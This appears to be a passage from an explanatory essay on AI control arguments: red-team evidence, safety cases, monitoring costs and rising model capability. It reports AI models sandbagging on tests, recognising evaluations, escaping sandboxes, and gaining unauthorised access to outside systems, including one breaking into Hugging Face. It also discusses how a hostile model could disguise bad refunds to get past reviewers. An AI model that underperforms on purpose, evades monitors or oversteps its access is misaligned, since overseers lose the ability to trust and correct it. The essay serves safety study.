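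The guarantee also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got these results with the best noise level for each size of change:

| Size of change | Correct label, certified against the change | Correct label, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes a larger radius possible but also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

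There is no guarantee outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger change, some base classifier with the same probabilities would give a different label, although the actual one might not. Many changes that people would consider trivial are much larger than the radius. Brightening a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by a tenth of the scale is a change of size about 39, roughly 60 times the radius in the example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes, but somebody still has to decide which changes matter. The proof also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that labels a cat as a dog may be certified to keep that wrong label.

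A similar certificate for an AI agent would need a measure of distance between plans. Changing one character in a computer command can completely change its effect, whereas faint changes to a few pixels don't change what a picture means to a person.

### Which control claims could turn out to be false?

One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because the attack may still come. Starting from this asymmetry, Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no possible observation could refute some security claims. The claim that a tested defence works is different, because an attacker can refute it.

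As a result, we can test whether a measure is sufficient for security, but not whether it is necessary. A single correct guess would refute the claim that a random password of more than 40 characters is sufficient to prevent guessing. To refute the claim that such a password is necessary, we would have to find a shorter one that nobody will ever guess, which nobody can observe. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who believes in long passwords can always reply that the trouble hasn't happened yet.

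The claim that a measure "improves security" can be just as hard to refute. If people who follow a rule suffer as much fraud as people who don't, a supporter can compare the rule to lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. Herley proposes saying in advance under what conditions the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and there is no difference, the claim was wrong.

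Without such a test, people keep adding precautions and never find a reason to drop one. Herley cites a calculation that remembering a different strong password for each of 100 accounts is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

We can sort claims about AI control in the same way:

| Claim | What would refute it? |
|---|---|
| No policy in Π gets harmful code past the protocol more than 0.1% of the time | A policy in Π that succeeds in 5 of 100 trials |
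| At most 10 gigabytes a day leave through this device | One day with 11 gigabytes |
| A second monitor improves safety | Nothing, until someone states the conditions |
| A second monitor will at least halve the red team's successes in 200 attacks | A smaller reduction |
| Without this monitor, the model will eventually cause a disaster | Nothing |

The worst-case claim does well by this standard as long as Π stays fixed. If the developer answers every successful attack by saying that the attacker's policy was not in Π, nobody can refute the claim. But a developer can also have honest reasons to narrow Π. For example, a developer who closes a network connection can exclude the policies that used it, publish the narrower claim and invite the red team to try again. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security to mathematics as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described it, where people improve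 theorems by finding counterexamples.

Herley also considers proofs, which depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do. A successful attack will reveal that an attacker was wrongly assumed to be unable to do something, but no observation will reveal that an attacker was wrongly assumed to be able to. The possibility that a model is hostile is a pessimistic assumption of this second kind, since no amount of good behaviour can rule it out. That is no reason to drop the precaution, but developers who rely only on behaviour will find reasons to add safeguards and none to remove them.

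### What a strong red team adds

Red-teaming is most useful for showing that bad safeguards don't work. If someone can repeat an attack on demand, the developer doesn't need statistics to confirm the flaw and knows what to repair. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a competition, reported by Zou and colleagues in 2025, in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products.

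A red team's failure is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the team. Let q₁ be the probability that the red team breaks an unsafe safeguard, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. Kaur shows that each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the safeguard is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is unsafe. If the red team has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe safeguard (q₁) and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one (q₀), a failed attempt reduces the developer's estimate from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 passive test prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand. If q₁ is only 20%, the failed attempt reduces the estimate only to 47%. If a team breaks safe and unsafe safeguards equally often, a failed attempt provides no evidence about whether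 the safeguard is safe, however high the team's success rate.

Estimating q₁ is difficult. A developer could plant ten flaws in a safeguard and see how many the red team finds. If it finds nine, q₁ is probably high for flaws of that kind, but the exercise provides little evidence about flaws that nobody thought to plant.

The red team's access matters too. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can in principle assess how people might misuse a model if they are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Testers may have a version without safety training, or be able to retrain the model to bring out a dangerous skill. Attackers can't do this unless they steal the model's weights, so the testers' conclusions depend on keeping the weights secure.

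Developers can give a red team similar advantages in a control evaluation. Suppose that the red team can read the protocol's code, study the reviewers' past decisions and rehearse 1,000 times before it picks its best attack. The model can do none of this and has only one attempt. If the red team would do at least as well as the model even without these advantages, and if it makes full use of them, then

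highest risk in Π ≤ risk of the red team's best attack.

The red team's result is now an upper bound. The developer has to show only that the model could not do better than the red team, and no longer that the red team tried every policy. Part of this is easy to check, such as whether the model has seen the code. Comparing their skill is harder, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can do it for a hostile AI system, which might use abilities that its testers never brought out.

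A developer can also limit the damage an attack could do if the red team's estimate turns out to be wrong. Suppose a company uses the protocol that reviews 99% of outputs to supervise a customer-service model that issues refunds. If reviewers miss 5% of bad refunds, as the red team estimated, the first bad refund has about a 6% chance of getting through. If a cleverer disguise raises the miss rate to 15%, that chance rises to about 16%. But if the payment system allows only 20 refunds a day of at most £50 each, the company still can't lose more than £1,000 a day in refunds.

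## Does the argument survive a more capable model?

If the company with the £1,000 refund limit replaces its customer-service model with a more capable one, the limit will still hold. But the red team's estimate that reviewers miss 5% of bad refunds may then be too low, because the new model may be better at disguising them.

### The same goal with more skill

Suppose two models both try to pay refunds to customers who don't exist, and both work under the protocol that reviews 99% of outputs. The first model's best excuse gets past a reviewer 5% of the time, and the second model's best excuse does so 40% of the time. The chance that the first bad refund gets through is then about 6% for the first model and 41% for the second. If the developer's limit is 10%, the protocol is safe enough for the first model but not for the second, even though both are trying to do the same thing.

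The 6% is the same whether the first model's goal is to get the money for itself or for a rival company, because it is already the figure for the model's best excuse. A worst-case claim can therefore be independent of a model's goals and still depend on its abilities, since the set Π includes only the policies that the model has the skill to carry out, whatever its goal.

Let Π₁ be the set for the weaker model and Π₂ the set for the stronger one. If the stronger model can do everything that the weaker one can, Π₂ contains all of Π₁, so

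highest risk in Π₁ ≤ highest risk in Π₂.

Showing that the left side is below the limit ε doesn't bound the right side. In practice, a new model may be better at some tasks and worse at others, but a developer can't count on it being worse at the dangerous ones.

Conservation of energy doesn't have this weakness. A better designer can bring a wind turbine closer to the Betz limit but can't get past it in an open wind. The revised limit of 59.8% came from a more realistic account of the wake, not from more skilled turbine design. The law covers every machine anyone could build, so engineers don't have to recheck it when machines improve.

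### How quickly abilities change

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one measure of a model's ability, using at least four scores for each model. According to Epoch AI, the highest index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

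In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is about as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it took 15 months instead of 29. The record was 162 in June 2026, so it rose by almost 12 points in five months, about twice the earlier rate.

The index doesn't measure how well a model can deceive a reviewer, and a high score doesn't mean that the model is good at every job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two highest scorers, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Even so, a developer who tested a safeguard in June would have had good reason to test it again in November.

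### Weaker overseers and weaker red teams

Many protocols rely on a weaker trusted model to judge the untrusted model's work. If a developer used GPT-5 to check Fable 5.2, the capability gap would be about the same as if GPT-4 were checking GPT-5. A weak checker can be good enough when checking is much easier than doing the work, as with matrix products, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for deciding whether a long business plan is honest.

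The developer could keep the gap from growing by upgrading the trusted model at the same time, but someone would then have to justify trusting a more capable model at each upgrade. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight that developers hand over to AI.

A red team's best attack gives an upper bound on the risk only if the red team would do at least as well as the model. Once the model becomes more skilled than the red team, the result becomes only a lower bound, and evaluators can't tell from the result alone that this has happened.

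One remedy is to put a copy of the untrusted model on the red team, so that the attacker is as capable as the model. This works only if the copy performs as well as it can, which a hostile model might not do.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. A hostile model could use it to seem less dangerous than it is, so that its developer applies weaker safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. It is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) explains, testers have to measure it against the model's real ability, which they may not know. In a simple form,

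test score = ability − amount held back.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with material unaccounted for. They can estimate the typical size of the measurement error, but a sandbagging model chooses how much to hold back.

More capable models may be better at sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers recorded each model's normal score on a general-knowledge test, then told it to aim for a particular score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging. Because the researchers asked for the underperformance, the experiment is stronger evidence that models can sandbag than that they would do so unasked.

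To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise them. Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. Li and colleagues separate this ability from the tendency to act on it, and they measured only the ability. The distinction matters because the two vary independently, according to research by Nayan and colleagues cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests.

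Researchers can sometimes find this recognition inside a model. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of it in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

There is also evidence that models can fail to recognise good tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish its staff's ordinary coding sessions from test runs on similar tasks, and the models did little better than guessing. But when asked, the two Anthropic models could distinguish real use from the institute's sabotage tests, which matter more for safety. The stronger of the two was a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. The released version scores 150 on Epoch's index, 24 points below the current record, so today's models might be better at recognising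 tests.

Li and colleagues ask models whether they are in a test, and treat the results as an upper limit on evaluation awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes honest answers, and that nobody has tested the assumption. A model that deliberately answered wrongly would seem less aware than it was.

Vishwarupe and colleagues work out what happens to a safety claim when behaviour differs between tests and real use. They define the evaluation differential as

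ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in tests and P_D is the rate in deployment, or real use. Suppose that a model acts covertly against its overseers in 5% of tests, and the developer needs the rate in real use to stay below 10%. The model seems to pass comfortably. But if other evidence suggests that being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the rate in real use is

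P_D = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25.

The claim is then false, although the test result seemed to support it. Other claims are safer. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, however it interpreted the situation. An upper limit on how often the model behaves badly also holds if the test makes bad behaviour more likely than real use does. Control evaluations try to ensure this by telling the red team to attack, but the red team must still be skilled enough.

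### A connection that nobody knew about

Even a correct estimate of a model's ability helps little if the boundary is in the wrong place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner had left them connected.

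In control-volume terms, the testers had drawn a surface around a few test machines and assumed nothing crossed it. Any limit they calculated for that region would not have held, because the real region included the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A weaker model might never have used the open connection. The mistake would have been the same, but no incident would have revealed it. A long record without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a boundary is complete if the models inside it were too weak to test it.

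Anthropic also didn't identify the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A second search, of roughly 481 million, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

Not every incident of this kind comes from a mistaken boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Those models were capable enough to get through a boundary that was meant to be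 closed.

Newer models are not necessarily worse behaved. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The improvement is a good reason to work on models' behaviour as well as on isolation, but a strict black-box argument can't rely on better behaviour.

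### Margins, retesting and expiry

A developer can allow for growing ability with a safety margin. Suppose a red team measures a risk of 2%, the developer's limit is 10%, and the risk doubles with every 10 points on Epoch's index. The risk would reach the limit after about 23 points, which would take 20 months at 14 points a year, but only 10 months at the pace of June to November 2026. The doubling rate is invented, and nobody has established a real one. A model that discovered a new kind of disguise could use up the whole margin at once.

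The developer can also repeat the tests for each new model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) argue in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that safeguards need continual testing and refinement, because models and attackers both keep changing. Better supporting software is another reason to retest, because it can make the same model more capable, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluation reports record the system's version, its environment and the methods testers used to bring out its abilities. With such a record, a developer can tell when a result no longer applies to the system in use.

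If a developer uses a new model internally for months and tests the safeguards only before public release, it will have spent those months relying on the old safety claim without any evidence that the claim still held.

A more cautious developer can write an expiry condition into the claim itself:

for every policy in Π, risk ≤ ε, as long as the model's ability is at most K.

Above the threshold K, the claim no longer applies, and the developer needs a new argument or stronger safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that at least 12 companies have published frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models become more capable. They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their protections in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons.

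Those three companies acted without proof that the danger was real, which is sensible when ability is hard to measure. A control argument could likewise lapse as soon as tests can no longer rule out that the model is more skilled than the red team. But sandbagging could make the tests falsely reassuring, so adding conditions that the model can't influence would help. For example, the argument could expire after six months, or apply only to models trained with less than a stated amount of computing power.

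The developer can also rely as much as possible on limits that don't depend on ability, such as those that come from counting what crosses the boundary. Even these usually come with premises that do depend on it:

| Premise | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|
| A link limited to 10 gigabytes a day needs 100 days to carry an incompressible terabyte | None |
| A first guess at a random six-digit code succeeds once in a million times | None, if the model has no clue to the code |
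| The network device enforces its limit | Weaker, if the model can find flaws in the device |
| Reviewers recognise 95% of bad refunds | Weaker |
| The red team is at least as skilled as the model | Fails once the model overtakes it |
| No single action causes more than L of harm | Weaker, unless something outside the model caps L |

Engineers may be able to strengthen the third premise by proving that the device's software is correct. The last premise is harder to protect. If a payment system caps every refund at £50, a more capable model can't lose the company more on one refund than a less capable model can. But if the company also lets the model send its customers 20 emails a day, a more persuasive model could do more damage with the same 20 emails.

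## How is the worst-case claim argued in practice, and what does it cost?

A developer who relies on a worst-case claim has to persuade others, such as its board, an auditor or a regulator, that the claim's premises hold. Companies in dangerous industries often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Aerospace companies and makers of self-driving cars now write them too.

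Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objectives define "safe enough". For example, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million a year.
- The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model, which safeguards are running and when the case expires.
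- The evidence includes test results, formal proofs and expert judgement.
- The argument explains why this evidence shows that the system meets the objectives.

Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer proves otherwise. A checklist of good practice wouldn't be enough, because a developer could follow every item and still have a dangerous system.

### Four kinds of argument

Besides control and trustworthiness arguments, Clymer and colleagues describe inability and deference arguments. They illustrate all four with a robber who might steal a diamond:

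| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Claim about the AI model | Does it depend on goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | No |
| Control | The robber is in jail | It couldn't cause a catastrophe under the restrictions in place | Not on the untrusted model's goals |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | It could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Yes |
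| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | Yes, on the adviser's |

The model's goals still matter indirectly to inability and control arguments, because a hostile model might sandbag in tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest training the model on human demonstrations of the test tasks to bring out hidden abilities, but add that researchers don't yet understand well when this works.

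They expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable. A model that could do half of all mental work by economic value would probably have some dangerous abilities, which would rule out an inability argument. A control argument can last longer because the red team knows the safeguards and can practise against them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, leaving developers to rely on trustworthiness.

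### A control argument as a tree of claims

Suppose the company with the refund model wants to show that the first bad refund has at most a 10% chance of getting through in the next six months. Its engineers have verified the software that picks refunds for review. The argument could look like this:

- Every refund goes through the protocol.
  - The model has no other way to pay out money. (Assumed, after a search)
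  - No employee switches the protocol off. (Assumed)
- Reviewers see enough of the refunds.
  - The software picks 99% of refunds, in a way that no model can predict. (Proved)
  - The company's computers run the software as written. (Assumed)
- Reviewers recognise enough of the bad refunds they see.
  - They miss 5% of the red team's best-disguised refunds. (Measured)
  - The model can't invent a better disguise than the red team's. (Assumed, with some support from tests)
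  - The model gets no better at disguises during the six months. (Assumed)

If all seven premises hold, the chance is about 6%, which meets the objective. But the company also has to allow for the possibility that a premise is false. If dᵢ is the probability that premise i is false, then

total risk ≤ risk if every premise holds + d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇.

If the company has a 1% doubt about each of the five assumptions and none about the other two premises, the upper limit rises from 6% to 11%, and the argument no longer shows that the objective is met. For a catastrophe with a limit of 0.1%, five equal doubts would have to be below 0.02% each, even if the risk were otherwise zero. It's hard to see how anyone could be that sure a red team is as skilled as a model. At such low limits, doubts about the argument can easily matter more than the calculated risk.

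The tree also shows why a measurement, such as the 5% miss rate, needs an argument connecting it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI safety cases because it supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no such argument.

### Who would check the argument?

Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team in a company write the safety case, another review it, and senior managers then decide whether to train or release the model. Governments could ask for safety cases to stay informed or to check that a developer has done enough. In nuclear power and some other industries, a regulator has to approve the safety case before granting a licence.

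The alternative to safety cases is to write specific rules, which are easier to enforce consistently and usually cheaper to follow. Buhl and colleagues still think safety cases suit the most advanced AI, because the technology changes quickly and the few companies developing it can afford the work. Safety cases depend heavily on the reviewers, who need to understand the technology and be independent enough to reject a weak case.

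Reviewers can also overlook a danger that the safety case never mentions. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which focus on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both, with outside experts writing the risk case, so that the AI system is effectively on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

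Feakins and colleagues also complain more broadly that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. A safety case written at the end can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, starting at the design stage. Starting early suits a control argument well, since it is easier to build a system with few connections than to search a finished one for connections nobody recorded.

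### Practice and rules in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by scoring its outputs. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

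*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The documentation has to cover alignment training as well as isolation and monitoring, so OpenAI is not relying on a strict black-box argument.

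The law requires less than a nuclear regulator would. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the rules in California and the European Union, covers publicly released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

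Britain has no law specifically for the most advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of independent checks on safety claims and weak controls on training and internal use.

Six large companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors could provide some of the independent review that safety cases need, but how much they can check will depend on their access and on the control standards due in January.

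### The cost of suspicion

Suppose that a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then face about 1,000 false alarms a day. If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those, it raises an average of 0.9 genuine alarms a day. The share of flags that are genuine is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f),

where h is the fraction of actions that are harmful, s is the fraction of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With these figures the share is 0.09%, or about one flag in 1,100.

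If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, the reviewers need 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for 31 people. They would go more than a day, on average, between genuine alarms. If boredom made them dismiss half of the genuine ones, the share of harmful actions they stopped would fall from 90% to 45%.

A second monitor could reduce the reviewers' work. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the genuine ones, reviewers would see about ten false alarms a day, and one alarm in 13 would be genuine. But the two monitors together would catch only 81% of harmful actions. They might catch even fewer if a hostile model chose actions that looked harmless to both.

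Slow reviews can also disrupt work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI stops a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the invented company, a flag would arrive every 86 seconds, so at least 11 people would have to be on duty day and night to keep up. With fewer, a growing backlog would soon stop harmless work.

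*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is a large increase, but trusting a model without monitoring it had done harm. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. After the breach, OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning.

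### Should we plan for the worst case?

Nobody knows how likely a particular model is to be hostile, and philosophers and economists disagree about how to decide when probabilities are unknown. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

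Rawls thought this rule made sense only when the people choosing had no reliable probabilities, cared little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and had other options that could turn out intolerably.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin leads to absurd choices. He imagined someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought people should estimate the probabilities as well as they can and choose the option with the best average outcome, weighing each outcome by how much it matters to them.

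A company could face a similar choice about an AI model. The figures are invented, in millions of pounds a year:

| Choice | If the model is loyal | If the model is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the model | 0 | 0 |
| Use it without a protocol | +10 | −100 |
| Use it with a protocol | +8 | −5 |

Under maximin, the company would not use the model at all, because even with the protocol it could lose £5 million. Harsanyi's method depends on p, the probability that the model is hostile. The average result, in £ million, is 10 − 110p without the protocol and 8 − 13p with it. The company should therefore skip the protocol if p is below about 2%, use it if p is between 2% and 62%, and do without the model if p is higher. If everyone puts p between 5% and 50%, they can agree on the protocol without agreeing on an exact value.

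The choice changes if an unguarded hostile model would do £100 billion of damage and the protocol leaves a 1% chance of that happening. If the company uses the model at all, the protocol is worth having even if p is only one in 50,000. But using the model is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.8%, because a hostile model would still do an expected £1 billion of damage under the protocol. Harsanyi's method can therefore lead to the same choice as maximin when a catastrophe is possible.

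Rawls's conditions also fit a catastrophe better than a few bad refunds, because a catastrophe is intolerable and nobody has a reliable probability for it. His condition that people care little about the gains is less clearly met, since a very capable model might help cure diseases.

You can make a worst-case claim about an AI model without using maximin for the whole decision. Harsanyi also developed the standard way to analyse games against an opponent of unknown type, in which a player assigns a probability to each type and works out what each would do. A hostile model would choose the strategy that suits it best, so treating its choice as random would underestimate the danger. The −5 in the table comes from the worst-case claim and is weighted by p. It may be too pessimistic, because the strategy that suits a hostile model best may not be the one that hurts the company most.

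### Objections to assuming hostility

Critics can object that the worst-case assumption wastes useful work and that, if nearly all models are loyal, nearly all the money spent on checking them protects nobody. Developers can reduce the waste by matching the checks to the possible loss, so that a £5 refund gets less review than a change to the payment software.

Treating a model as untrusted can also let it do more work, because a company may give it access to its accounts only if a protocol limits the damage it could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes uncertainty about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of AI agents as a barrier to adopting them. But a developer that pays an extra 20% for monitoring may still lose business to one that doesn't.

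Planning for a hostile model also covers honest mistakes in principle, because the set of policies Π includes careless ones, and a cap on refunds limits mistakes as well as theft. But a red team looking for cunning attacks may never test for a misplaced decimal point, so the developer needs to measure ordinary errors separately.

Ordinary errors also have an easier remedy, which is redundancy. Clymer and colleagues compare it to fitting separate brakes to each wheel of a car. If an agent and two watchdog models each fail in one task in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one task in a billion. If the failures share a cause, such as a flaw in the models' shared training data, all three could fail together in as many as one task in 1,000.

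Misuse by people inside the boundary is harder to address. One can assume that the model's users are hostile too, as Clymer and colleagues do. But the employees who run the protocol belong to the trusted base, and the refund company assumed that none of them would switch it off. The company could require two people to approve any change and keep records that nobody can alter, so that at least one dishonest employee couldn't disable the protocol alone. It can't replace these precautions by assuming that the model is hostile.

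The most far-reaching objection is that control may delay work on making models trustworthy. If control arguments eventually fail, a developer who has relied on them for years could be left with a very capable model and no good reason to trust it. Clymer and colleagues think trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances, which nobody can produce on a schedule.

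Defenders of control can reply that it gives researchers time for this work, and that models working under a protocol can help with it. Monitoring also produces examples of bad behaviour for researchers to study. OpenAI's guidelines, for instance, call for experiments to find the cause of serious incidents. This is a good reply if developers use the time for that research. A developer could instead treat each successful control argument as permission to build a more capable model, and then control arguments would stop holding sooner.
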